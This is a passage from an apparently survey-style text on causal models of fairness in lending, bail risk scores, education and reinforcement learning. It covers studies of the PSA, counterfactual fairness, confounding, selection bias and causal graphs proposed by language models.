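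This argument assumes help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works only for students who are failing mathematics, for example, individual data would still be valuable. The study also did not test what happens when struggling schools receive more money. School-level data may predict dropout because poor families live nearby, in which case supporting those families might do more than funding the school. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their findings to places as different as New York City.

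The study weakens the case for investing in more accurate individual scores. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

### Who pays, and who has the authority?

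Leaving the credit-card system unchanged puts the burden on rejected applicants. Changing the classifier moves that burden to the bank, which would wrongly approve about 46% of group 0 if it used separate cut-offs to equalise the average shortfalls. A subsidy instead costs taxpayers $3,400 per member of group 0 under the main policy.

An SCM can help estimate these costs, but it does not determine who should bear them. One principle is that whoever caused the disparity should pay. If incomes in group 0 vary more because employers offer its members insecure work, a public subsidy makes taxpayers pay for a disparity those employers caused. Another principle is that those who benefit should contribute. In the model of Chen and colleagues, subsidies can also raise the lender's profit, because more applicants become able to repay. That would be a reason to ask lenders for part of the money, although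 the paper does not settle how to weigh the expense against the lender's gains.

The organisation that ought to pay for a change to the system may not have the power to make it. A state education department can publish risk scores on its own, but it usually needs the legislature to act before large sums can move between districts. The planner in the study by Khotanlou and colleagues can move places from one lender to another, which no authority normally does in consumer lending. Competing banks that divided up customers might also break antitrust law.

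Subsidies for a particular group face legal limits too. American courts apply their strictest standard of review to government programmes that select people by race. In 2021, federal courts blocked a debt-relief programme for farmers from racial minorities, and Congress repealed it the following year. In the credit-card example, the agency could avoid this problem by paying $15,000 to anyone in either group who is more than $15,000 below the average income. Rejected members of group 1 would then be $6,000 short on average, while those in group 0 would still be $9,200 short, a gap of $3,200 instead of $1,200. The policy would also cost $1,000 more per member of group 1.

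A faulty classifier still needs to be fixed, even when societal interventions are available. A lender that uses a biased label can replace it without a new law, and rejected applicants should not have to wait for one. The case for a societal intervention is strongest when, as in the credit-card example, the classifier is accurate and the disparity comes from differences in income.

### What the models leave out

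People may respond to a policy in ways that change equations the planner treated as fixed. Under the $15,000 subsidy, a person who is $14,800 short could qualify by earning $300 less. Most of the models above leave out such responses. Chen and colleagues do let applicants misreport their finances, but they keep the classifier fixed. A real lender might raise its threshold once more applicants could meet it.

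The New York studies also leave out politics. They take the budget as given, but voters and legislators decide how large it is, and their support may depend on who receives the money. A plan that sends every teacher to a few neighbourhoods might reduce disparity the most in theory and still fail to pass, while a less efficient plan that helps more districts could last longer.

Policies can also have different effects on a large scale. Paying one school to hire a calculus teacher is simple, but if 100 schools recruit at once, some will take teachers from other schools, whose students will be worse off. Housing subsidies may similarly push up rents in the neighbourhoods people move to. California had a similar problem after smaller classes raised test scores in a Tennessee experiment and the state began reducing its own class sizes in 1996. Schools across the state had to hire many inexperienced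 and uncertified teachers, and Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that this offset part of the benefit.

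## What happens once predictions are acted on?

The causal graph can continue past the prediction Ŷ to the decision D, and then to the outcome and the applicant's features the next time they apply. An official may make the decision, using Ŷ as one input.

### A risk score in court

Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions see a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether a newly arrested person must pay cash bail. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. Local rules turn the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

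*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, so this was effectively random. The first year's data cover the first case of each of 1,891 people. The table shows how many received a signature bond, which required only that they sign a promise to return to court.

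| Signature bond | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 64 of 81 (79%) | 67 of 73 (92%) |
| White women | 91 of 115 (79%) | 104 of 131 (79%) |
| Non-white men | 261 of 366 (71%) | 258 of 368 (70%) |
| White men | 289 of 381 (76%) | 276 of 376 (73%) |
| Everyone | 705 of 943 (75%) | 705 of 948 (74%) |

The score made almost no difference overall. It may have made the judge a little more lenient towards women, as the share of women given signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, but chance could easily produce a rise of that size among 400 women.

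*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But the score had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suggest this was probably because the score was poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and because bail seemed to deter only about 5% of those arrested. If bail deters so few people, even a perfect risk score could not have improved outcomes much.

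Removing the judge would not have helped either. Using the first year's data, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

In Dane County, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial, in four Utah counties, where the recommendations tended to be more lenient than the judges' decisions. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges released 28% of people on those terms if they had seen the recommendation and 20% if they had not. The ratings use the same formula in both states, so an audit of the formula could not have predicted this difference. Whether the score improved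 decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs the different harms. The more one counts cash bail as a harm in itself, the more the evidence favours showing judges the score.

Evidence on race from other courts is mixed. The review *Man and machine* (2026) cites a survey of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact but also few good studies. It also describes sentencing research in which judges who departed from an algorithm's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) reports a similar pattern in an online experiment, where participants were more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimate if the defendant was black.

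### Comparing people whom the decision would affect alike

A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene. Suppose two people each have a 30% chance of rearrest without bail, and bail would cut that to 5% for the first but make no difference for the second. They have the same risk score, but the judge has a reason to impose bail only on the first.

In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) base a definition of fairness on this distinction. Y(0) is whether a person would be rearrested without cash bail, and Y(1) is whether they would be with it.

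| Type | Y(0) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 |
| Risky | 1 | 1 |

Principal fairness requires that, among people of the same type, the decision does not depend on the protected attribute A:

P(D = 1 | A, Y(0), Y(1)) = P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1)).

Unlike counterfactual fairness, which concerns the effects of the protected attribute A, principal fairness concerns the effects of the decision, so an auditor applying it does not have to work out what a woman's record would have been had she been a man.

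Principal fairness can also give a different result from a test based only on risk without bail. Suppose each group contains 40 people who would be rearrested without bail. In group 0, 30 are preventable and 10 are risky, while in group 1, 10 are preventable and 30 are risky. A judge who imposes bail on 80% of preventable people and 40% of risky people in each group satisfies principal fairness for these types. But she imposes bail on 28 of the 40 in group 0 and only 20 of the 40 in group 1, so a test that doesn't separate the two types would show a disparity.

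Nobody can observe a person's type, but researchers can estimate how common each type is. If 30% of people with a certain record are rearrested after release without bail, and 22% after release with bail, then 70% are safe, 22% are risky and the remaining 8% are preventable. This calculation assumes that bail never causes anyone to offend, which could be false if paying it leaves someone short of money. It also assumes that the records include everything relevant that the judge knew. That is doubtful in Dane County, where lawyers sometimes told the judge about a person's job and family. It is more plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files that the researchers obtained.

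In the first year's data from Dane County, the judge was more likely to impose cash bail on men than on women of the same type, and the score seemed to widen this difference. The increase was statistically significant only for some types when the outcome was violent crime, which had just 109 cases. The score had no significant effect on the difference between white and non-white men.

Like equalized odds, principal fairness allows any bias in the recorded outcome, such as extra arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

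### When equal approval rates lower a group's credit scores

A lending decision can also change the features a lender later uses to judge the same person. Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. In simulations using American credit data, they assumed that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

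Suppose a bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default, so that it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. It has these applicants:

| Chance of repaying | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 400 |
| 50% | 80 | 0 |
| 40% | 100 | 400 |

To make the most profit, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 10% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. If a regulator requires equal approval rates, the bank profits most by approving half of each group. It would lose more by turning away good borrowers in group 1, which is four times as large, than by making bad loans in group 0.

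| Policy | Approved in group 0 | Change in group 0's average score | Change in group 1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 of 200 | +5.25 | +26.25 |
| Equal approval rates | 100 of 200 | −9.75 | +26.25 |

Under equal approval rates, 58 of the 100 borrowers in group 0 repay and 42 default. Repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150, so the group's total changes by 58 × 75 − 42 × 150 = −1,950 points, an average of −9.75 across its 200 members. The rule therefore widens the gap in credit scores next year, even though it achieves demographic parity in this year's approvals.

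The result depends heavily on how likely the additional borrowers are to repay. If the 80 people with a 50% chance of repaying had a 75% chance instead, equal approval rates would raise group 0's average score by 12.75 points, more than the profit-maximising policy would. Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In their model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers the average, provided that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even on a loan than a borrower needs for their expected score to rise.

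These results come from a model that assumes how credit scores change, not from observations of what happened after a lender adopted a fairness rule. A credit score is also an incomplete measure of welfare, since someone who defaults may still have used the loan to get through an illness.

### Unrolling the graph over time

In the lending model, a person's score affects the bank's decision and the decision affects the score. Drawn with one node for each, the graph would contain a cycle. Elliot Creager and colleagues avoid this in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020) by giving every variable a separate node for each period. Write Sₜ for a person's score in year t. The equations are

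Dₜ := 1 if Sₜ is at least the cut-off for group A, otherwise 0

Yₜ := 1 if Uₜ < r(Sₜ), otherwise 0

Sₜ₊₁ := Sₜ + Dₜ × (75 if Yₜ = 1, or −150 if Yₜ = 0)

Here Yₜ is whether the person would repay, r(s) is the chance of repayment at score s, and Uₜ is uniform between 0 and 1. This year's score affects this year's decision, which affects next year's score. Every arrow points to the same year or a later one, so the graph has no cycles and all the usual methods for SCMs apply.

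Some effects may not appear until the second year. Suppose the cut-off is 620, and many applicants have a score of 650 and a 70% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all. People who reach 725 then have an 80% chance of repaying their next loan.

| | At the start | After one loan | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 650 | 657.5 | 678.5 |
| Below the cut-off | 0% | 30% | 44% |

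The average score rises every year, while each year more people fall below the cut-off. Those people cannot recover in this model, because only a repaid loan raises a score. Liu and colleagues' one-step model would correctly predict the first year's rise of 7.5 points, but not how many people the bank would eventually shut out. It also cannot predict whether refused applicants stop applying, or whether the bank moves its cut-off as scores change.

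In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2024) argues that causal graphs cannot represent feedback because they are not allowed to contain cycles, and proposes adding system dynamics. This method simulates quantities that build up or run down over time, such as the number of people with a good credit record, and the flows between them. Lam's objection applies to a graph of a single period but not to one unrolled over several periods. System dynamics is still a convenient way to explore a loop in which refusals leave people with thin credit records, which lead to more refusals. But because it models totals, it cannot be used to work out what would have happened to a particular applicant, whereas an SCM can.

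### Evaluating a policy that nobody has tried

If a bank knows the equations of the causal model, it can test a new lending rule by simulation. Usually it knows only its own rule. Creager and colleagues point out that it can then use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of a new rule from records collected under an old one.

One way to estimate what a new policy would have achieved is to reweight the records of past decisions. Suppose a bank used to approve half of its borderline applicants at random, and a new policy would approve 80% of them. Each past approval in this group then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each refusal counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. This works as long as the old policy sometimes made every decision the new one would make and no unrecorded factor influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

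Over several periods, the method multiplies each person's weights together. Someone approved ten times in a row would count about 110 times (1.6¹⁰), so a handful of people could determine the result. Long-term effects are therefore much harder to estimate than immediate ones. The method also assumes that people and other lenders respond to the new policy as they did to the old.

The Utah study includes a one-step evaluation of this kind. Imai and colleagues estimated how simple decision rules that no judge had used would have performed on the recorded cases. For some ways of weighing the downsides, the best rule would have led to far less cash bail than the judges imposed.

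### Working against the process or with it

A decision-maker can work against an unequal data-generating process by offsetting its effects at each decision, or work with it by choosing decisions whose later effects reduce the inequality. In the lending example, equal approval rates work against the process when the additional borrowers have a 50% chance of repaying. The loans lower their scores on average, so the bank would have to make a larger correction the following year. If the additional borrowers have a 75% chance of repaying, the same rule works with the process, because the loans help some of them qualify without special treatment next time.

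Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguish fairness in the process that generated the data, in the prediction, and in the impact of the resulting decision. They argue that the method of analysis has to match the kind of fairness one wants. For example, a music school might want only to be fair to this year's applicants, or it might also take responsibility for how admission affects their development and their communities. Testing this year's admission rates is enough only for the narrower aim.

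Working with the process usually takes longer, and some people need help now. A person wrongly refused a place this year gains nothing from a policy that equalises preparation over the next decade. The school could do both, but it would need to check that the short-term correction does not undermine the longer-term one.

### Equal decisions and equal results

Treating two groups alike may not benefit them equally. A training programme may admit men and women at the same rate, but women with young children may find it harder to finish. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls equality in decisions "action fairness" and equality in their results "outcome fairness". In one version of the framework, both definitions compare people from different groups who have the same record.

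They prove that a policy can achieve both exactly only if neither group does strictly better than the other whichever decision its members receive. In two invented programmes, people with the same record have these chances of finding a job:

| | Men, admitted | Women, admitted | Men, refused | Women, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Programme 2 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

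In programme 1, men are 10 percentage points more likely than women to get a job whether or not they are admitted, so equal admission rates always leave that gap. To close it, the programme could admit all of the women and two-thirds of the men, which would give both groups a 50% chance of a job.

In programme 2, admitting half of each group gives everyone a 40% chance, so the policy is fair in both senses. But both groups would do better if everyone were admitted, with men having a 60% chance and women a 50% chance. Bian and colleagues' method first finds the policies with the best combinations of action and outcome fairness, then picks the one with the highest reward. It selects an exactly fair policy where one exists, so here it would admit half of each group. An organisation that cares about how well people do, as well as how equally, should therefore set a minimum for each group's results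 before using the method.

When exact fairness is impossible, as it usually is in practice, the method looks for a compromise. Bian and colleagues tested it on records of 335 students who had applied to an entrepreneurship programme with at most 179 places, using gender as the protected attribute. Compared with the policy that maximised the share of students who went on to work in start-ups, theirs reduced the measure of unequal admissions from 0.68 to 0.09 and the measure of unequal results from 0.12 to 0.06. The expected share working in start-ups fell only from 23% to 22%. The records are real, but a statistical model estimated the new policy's results. A second test, on Belgian car insurance, is less realistic because the researchers had to generate the premiums, which were missing from the dataset.

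### Fair decisions week after week

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions, accounting for how each one affects the next. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends counterfactual fairness to this setting with an SCM unrolled over time. Under this extension, decisions must be counterfactually fair at every step, given the same earlier decisions.

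The main application is PowerED, a 12-week programme to reduce misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week, a learning system chose between a short automated phone call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor, based partly on how much pain the patient reported. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons. The system might therefore underestimate their pain and offer them fewer calls from counsellors, even if it never sees their ethnicity.

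To prevent this, the new method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of each group. If a Hispanic patient's pain score is at the 30th percentile for Hispanic patients with a similar history, her counterfactual score is the 30th-percentile score among comparable non-Hispanic patients. The next week's estimate builds on this one. The system receives both the actual and the counterfactual scores, so its inputs would be the same whichever group she belonged to. As in Silva's lending example, this relies on an assumption that no data can confirm, here that people would keep their rank if they changed group.

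In simulations where the assumption held, the method was fairer than every other trained policy but earned less reward than an unconstrained one. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to the records of 207 PowerED patients. The table shows how often a weekly decision would have changed if the patient had belonged to the other group.

| Policy | Ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the protected attribute | 46% | 66% |
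| Leaves it out | 17% | 6% |
| New method | 10% | 9% |
| Chooses calls at random | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out the protected attribute removed most of the unfairness, and for sex it did slightly better than the new method. These percentages rely on the new method's own estimates of the counterfactual scores, which may favour that method.

The policies also differed very little in their expected benefit to patients. In the analysis of ethnicity, the estimated total reward was 57.26 for the new method and 56.92 for random choice, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 across repeated runs. The records therefore provide little evidence that any of the trained policies would reduce opioid misuse more than choosing calls at random. Random choice is also perfectly fair by this definition. PowerED was a real deployment, but no patient has yet received calls under the new policy.

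## Can the causal model be known well enough to rely on?

Most causal studies of fairness depend on a model that researchers assumed rather than established. The graph could have a missing, unnecessary or reversed arrow. An unrecorded factor could affect two of the variables, a problem called unmeasured confounding. Even if the graph and every average are right, the model could be wrong about what would have happened to a particular person. Better data or an experiment can often expose a wrong arrow or a hidden factor, but no experiment can check a counterfactual about an individual.

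### One coin, two models

The coin-toss admissions example from the second section isolates the problem with individual counterfactuals. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' version, the coin U lands on 1 or 0, a feature X equals U in group 1 and 1 − U in group 0, and the classifier approves anyone with X = 1. The table compares this model with one in which X equals U in both groups.

| | X = U in both groups | X = U in group 1, X = 1 − U in group 0 |
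|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Approved in group 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Average effect of group on approval | 0 | 0 |
| People whose decision would change with their group | 0% | 100% |

Both models fit the same records, and even an experimenter who could assign people to groups at random could not tell them apart. Yet the classifier is counterfactually fair to everyone in one model and to nobody in the other.

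Approval rates put some limits on the share of people who would get a different decision in the other group. If a bank approves 10% of each group and nothing confounds the comparison, that share is at most 20%, because everyone in it must be among the 10% who would be approved as members of group 0 or the 10% who would be approved as members of group 1. If the bank instead approves half of each group, the share could be anything from 0 to 100%.

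Counterfactual fairness and individually fair recourse both depend on an assumption that no data can test. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge this for classifiers that use inferred background terms. An auditor who needs only average effects can ignore this problem.

### A missing arrow

A mistake in the graph is easier to find but can be just as damaging. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 credit applicants and built a direct penalty for women into one version of the data. They measured the share of people whose predicted outcome would change if changing their sex had an effect only through paths that count as discriminatory. The share was 43% with the correct graph, 1% when they left out the arrow from sex to the outcome, and 44.5% when they instead added an arrow that didn't belong.

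The 1% follows almost directly from the definition, because an audit that measures effects along the model's arrows will miss any effect whose arrow was left out. Including an unnecessary arrow usually does less harm, since its effect can be estimated from the data and found to be close to zero. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow belongs should therefore normally include it, though this doesn't help when the dispute is about the arrow's direction.

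Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, so analysts often turn to causal discovery algorithms, which search for graphs that fit the data. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three of them on the Adult census data. One found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. Another also found the direct arrow from sex but found no path from race. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, could confirm only a path from marital status. An analyst who used only one of these algorithms might report that race does not affect salary, when the algorithm had merely found no such path under its own assumptions.

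In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) build this uncertainty into the audit. They resample the dataset many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and collect every graph that fits. They then calculate counterfactuals under each graph and report the range of results. In a test on artificial data, they varied the information they gave the algorithm about the protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives the results for one of their classifiers.

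| What the algorithm was told | Negative predictions in group 0 that would be positive in group 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 57.9% | 50–67% |
| A has no arrow to X₁ | 0.4% | 0–7% |

The intervals in the last two rows do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. Adding an assumption can narrow an interval even if the assumption is false.

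On the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues gave the algorithm only the information that race, age and sex come before criminal history and do not affect one another. Depending on the classifier, between 27% and 42% of white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. The estimates varied little between graphs, with an interval at most five percentage points wide for each classifier. But the method assumes that there are no hidden variables, so any association between race and prior convictions has to come from arrows in the graph.

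### Bounds that allow for hidden causes

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allowed for hidden causes and reached a very different conclusion. They audited the COMPAS score itself, whereas Valério and colleagues had trained their own classifiers on the data. Rho and colleagues also built their graph using a discovery algorithm and background knowledge. It connects race to the score only through hidden common causes, such as where people live, so on this graph the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

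When the graph has hidden causes, the data usually cannot determine an effect exactly, so Rho and colleagues calculate bounds. They show that for four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, a hidden factor with 17 categories can represent any pattern in the data together with the effect of interest. Their algorithm can therefore sample thousands of models that fit the data, calculate the effect in each and report the range. The table shows their 95% intervals, in percentage points, for the chance of a score above 5 out of 10.

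| | African-American compared with others | Over 30 compared with under 30 | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 25.4 | −20.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct effect | 0 (from the graph) | −45.1 to −3.3 | 0 (from the graph) |
| Indirect effect | 0 (from the graph) | −11.1 to −3.5 | −2.0 to 16.6 |
| Spurious effect | 23.5 to 27.7 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The result for race looks precise only because the graph rules out the other two effects, so the spurious effect must account for the whole gap. The wide intervals for sex better show the limits of the data, which can't determine whether men's higher scores come from an effect of sex on their criminal records or from something else associated with sex.

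Rho and colleagues describe the spurious effect as how much more likely a person would be to get a high score if they had been African-American. This conflicts with their own graph, in which changing a person's race would leave the score unchanged. They argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair because nobody knows all its causes.

The intervals are also not worst-case limits, because they exclude 5% of the sampled models. Which models they exclude depends partly on the algorithm's starting assumptions about hidden factors. The true effect could therefore lie outside an interval even with unlimited data.

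### How much confounding would it take?

Bounds like these are wide because they allow hidden factors of any strength. Sensitivity analysis can give narrower answers by calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Jerome Cornfield used this kind of reasoning in the debate over smoking and lung cancer.

In the lending model from the first section, members of group 1 earn 2 units more, and the bank can correct for this by scoring applicants on X − 2A instead of income X. Suppose part of the gap comes from an unrecorded confounder, such as group 1 living in richer regions. The table shows how much a person's score would change if they belonged to the other group but lived in the same region.

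| Score | None of the gap is confounded | Half of it is | All of it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X − 2A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X − 1.5A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The corrected score X − 2A is fairer than income alone if less than half of the gap comes from the confounder, and less fair if more than half does. The bank cannot tell from its records which is true, but someone who knows the regions might be able to judge whether the confounder could plausibly account for half of the gap.

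Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, automate this reasoning for larger models. In their law-school example, they build a fair predictor on the assumption that the background terms for a student's earlier grades and entrance exam score are independent. They then allow the terms to be correlated, up to some maximum, and search for the correlation that would make the predictor most unfair. An auditor can also start with an unacceptable level of unfairness and find how much correlation would produce it. Kilbertus and colleagues report that even under strong confounding, the fairness of counterfactually fair predictors deteriorated less than that of standard ones. But the hidden factor in this example is unrelated to race. The confounder in the lending table is a more serious problem because it is associated with A itself,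 and there the correction can do more harm than good.

An audit can still detect a large effect despite substantial confounding. When Kareem and Çeliktaş added a hidden factor to their simulated loans, the lower bound on the share of people harmed never fell below about 21%, well above the 5% they treated as acceptable. But the same audit missed the discrimination entirely when the causal graph lacked one arrow.

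A designer can also account for possible confounding during training. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds on causal fairness measures for several kinds of hidden confounding, and presents a neural network with a guaranteed limit on the worst-case unfairness of its predictions. If the bank in the lending example is confident that the confounder explains no more than half of the gap, X − 1.5A is the safest of the three scores, because it can be wrong by at most 0.5.

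The same score could be a compromise between two experts, one who believes that none of the gap is confounded and one who believes that half of it is. No score of the form X − kA is exactly fair according to both. *When Worlds Collide* (2017), by Chris Russell and colleagues, describes a method that trains a predictor with a penalty for unfairness under each of several competing models. They showed on law-school and COMPAS data that predictions can be approximately fair under more than one model at once. However, experts have to supply the models, and the method does not protect against unfairness if all of them are wrong.

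### People who never applied

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, found a flaw in the way most researchers calculate counterfactuals. The usual models assume that the background terms are independent and that nothing affects both A and another variable. Together these assumptions imply ignorability:

X(a) is independent of A, for every a.

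Ignorability means that if the members of group 0 had belonged to group 1, they would have looked, as a group, exactly like the people who are actually in group 1. It holds in a randomized trial because chance decides who is in each group. In data on law-school applicants, it would mean that if the men had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied, with the same range of results as the women who did apply. Fawkes and colleagues point out that this would be absurd for the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female.

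They also discuss a disability that halves the time a student can study. In a version with invented numbers, ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among people with and without the disability, and the disability lowers exam scores by 20 points. The most able half of people without the disability apply to law school, but only the most able tenth of those with it do.

| | Applicants without the disability | Applicants with the disability |
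|---|---|---|
| Ability | 50 to 100 | 90 to 100 |
| Average ability | 75 | 95 |
| Average exam score | 75 | 75 |

A model fitted only to data on applicants will estimate that the disability has no average effect on scores. For an applicant with the disability who scored 75, it will predict that she would also have scored 75 without it, when in fact she would have scored 95. A predictor that treats her as an average applicant is counterfactually fair under this model, but it doesn't correct for the disadvantage she overcame.

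Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for applicants only if ignorability holds among the applicants. This requires a change of group to multiply everyone's chance of applying by the same factor. In this example, the disability would have to reduce each person's chance to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, since 10% apply instead of 50%. But with the disability, people with an ability of 60 would stop applying, while people with an ability of 95 would still apply.

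Many standard datasets have this problem. The law-school data behind several tests of counterfactual fairness covers only people who got into law school, and COMPAS covers only people who were arrested. Counterfactuals from these datasets are doubtful even if the graph is right. Analysts could fit models with dependent background terms, but they would need data on the wider population to know what form the dependence takes. Even a bank that keeps its rejected applications would still have no data on people who never applied.

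### Graphs from a language model

Language models can propose a causal graph from the names and descriptions of the variables alone. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of asking for one. Their main test used a reference graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. In that graph, sex affects brain volume, which affects the score on a cognitive test, and the total effect of sex is clearly negative. They ran each method five times and estimated the effect of sex from each resulting graph.

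| What the model was asked for | Average number of wrong arrows | Runs that found the negative effect of sex |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of variables at a time | 17.8 | 1 of 5 |
| The effects of one variable at a time | 13.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Several whole graphs, which it then merged and revised | 9.4 | 0 of 5 |

An arrow counts as wrong if it is missing, extra or reversed. The method with the most accurate graphs overall did worst at estimating the effect of sex, which was the effect that mattered for fairness. In four of its five runs, the final graph had no arrows out of sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. The model's early drafts had included such arrows, but merging and revising the drafts usually removed them. Losing one arrow out of 19 barely changes an overall accuracy score, but it can remove the whole effect that an audit is meant to detect.

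The model was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Current models are far more capable and may make fewer of these mistakes, although Nagesh and colleagues did not test any. Several conventional algorithms that work from data alone also missed the path.

Checking such a graph is difficult at any level of capability, because a real audit has no reference graph to compare it with. An auditor can use data to test some of the independences the graph implies, but not most claims about hidden causes. The auditor can at least check whether any arrows leave the protected attribute, a check that would have exposed four of the five failures in the last row. Nagesh and colleagues suggest keeping these arrows unless the model gives a reason to delete them. An invented arrow is harder to spot. When the model considered one pair of variables at a time, it added a direct arrow from sex to the test score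 in four runs, and in one run the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

### When people disagree about the model

An institution that can choose its causal graph after an accusation may pick one that clears it. Kareem and Çeliktaş would require a lender to publish its graph before using a classifier, mark each path as acceptable or unacceptable, and attach a digital fingerprint of the graph to every decision. The lender could then no longer change the graph unnoticed, but it could still publish one that omits an important arrow. The two experts who drew up the graph for Kareem and Çeliktaş's study mostly agreed, scoring 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A lender and its critics would probably agree less.

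Álvarez (*Implementing Causal Perception*, 2026) objects to the way Russell and colleagues merge competing models, because merging treats disagreement as noise. Álvarez built two models of a German credit dataset that differ by a single arrow, from sex to credit risk, and then used each one to make decisions about the same 300 applicants.

| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
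| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Chance of ranking a good borrower above a bad one | 56% | 56% |

The two models made different decisions about 65 applicants, or 22%. The data provide little evidence about which model is right. Both models rank borrowers equally badly, and the estimated weight of the disputed arrow, 0.383, has such a large standard error that the true weight could be close to zero.

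The experiment is closer to a comparison of two systems, since only the model with the arrow uses sex directly to predict risk, although Álvarez presents it as two views of one system's fairness. The sharp cut-off also magnifies the difference, because each model's predictions are bunched together. The experiment still shows that whether someone gets a loan can depend on a doubtful arrow.

To handle such disagreements, Zanna and colleagues propose that a fairness claim should carry only as much authority as its causal support justifies. Analysts should disclose any assumption that could change the conclusion, let others challenge it with plausible alternatives, and be able to report that a question is unresolved. Institutions should match their actions to the strength of the evidence. A Causal Card would record all this and rate each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.

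By this standard, the claim that COMPAS is counterfactually fair to Black defendants is assumption-sensitive at best, because it depends on whether race influences criminal records or is only associated with them through hidden causes. A court should not treat Rho and colleagues' graph as proof that the score is fair.

Zanna and colleagues have not tested the cards with auditors, and they give no general rule for deciding which alternative models are plausible enough to count. Without one, a company could commission a rival graph whenever it wanted an unwelcome finding rated as unresolved. They recognise that institutions may exaggerate uncertainty to delay a remedy, and say the risk of serious harm can justify precautions before the cause is certain.

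### Does a wider model need more assumptions?

For each pair of variables in a causal model, the analyst has to decide whether there is an arrow, which way it points, and whether a hidden factor affects both. Four variables form 6 pairs, and ten form 45. An auditor checking demographic parity needs only two approval rates, so a critic could see this as a reason to test only the classifier.

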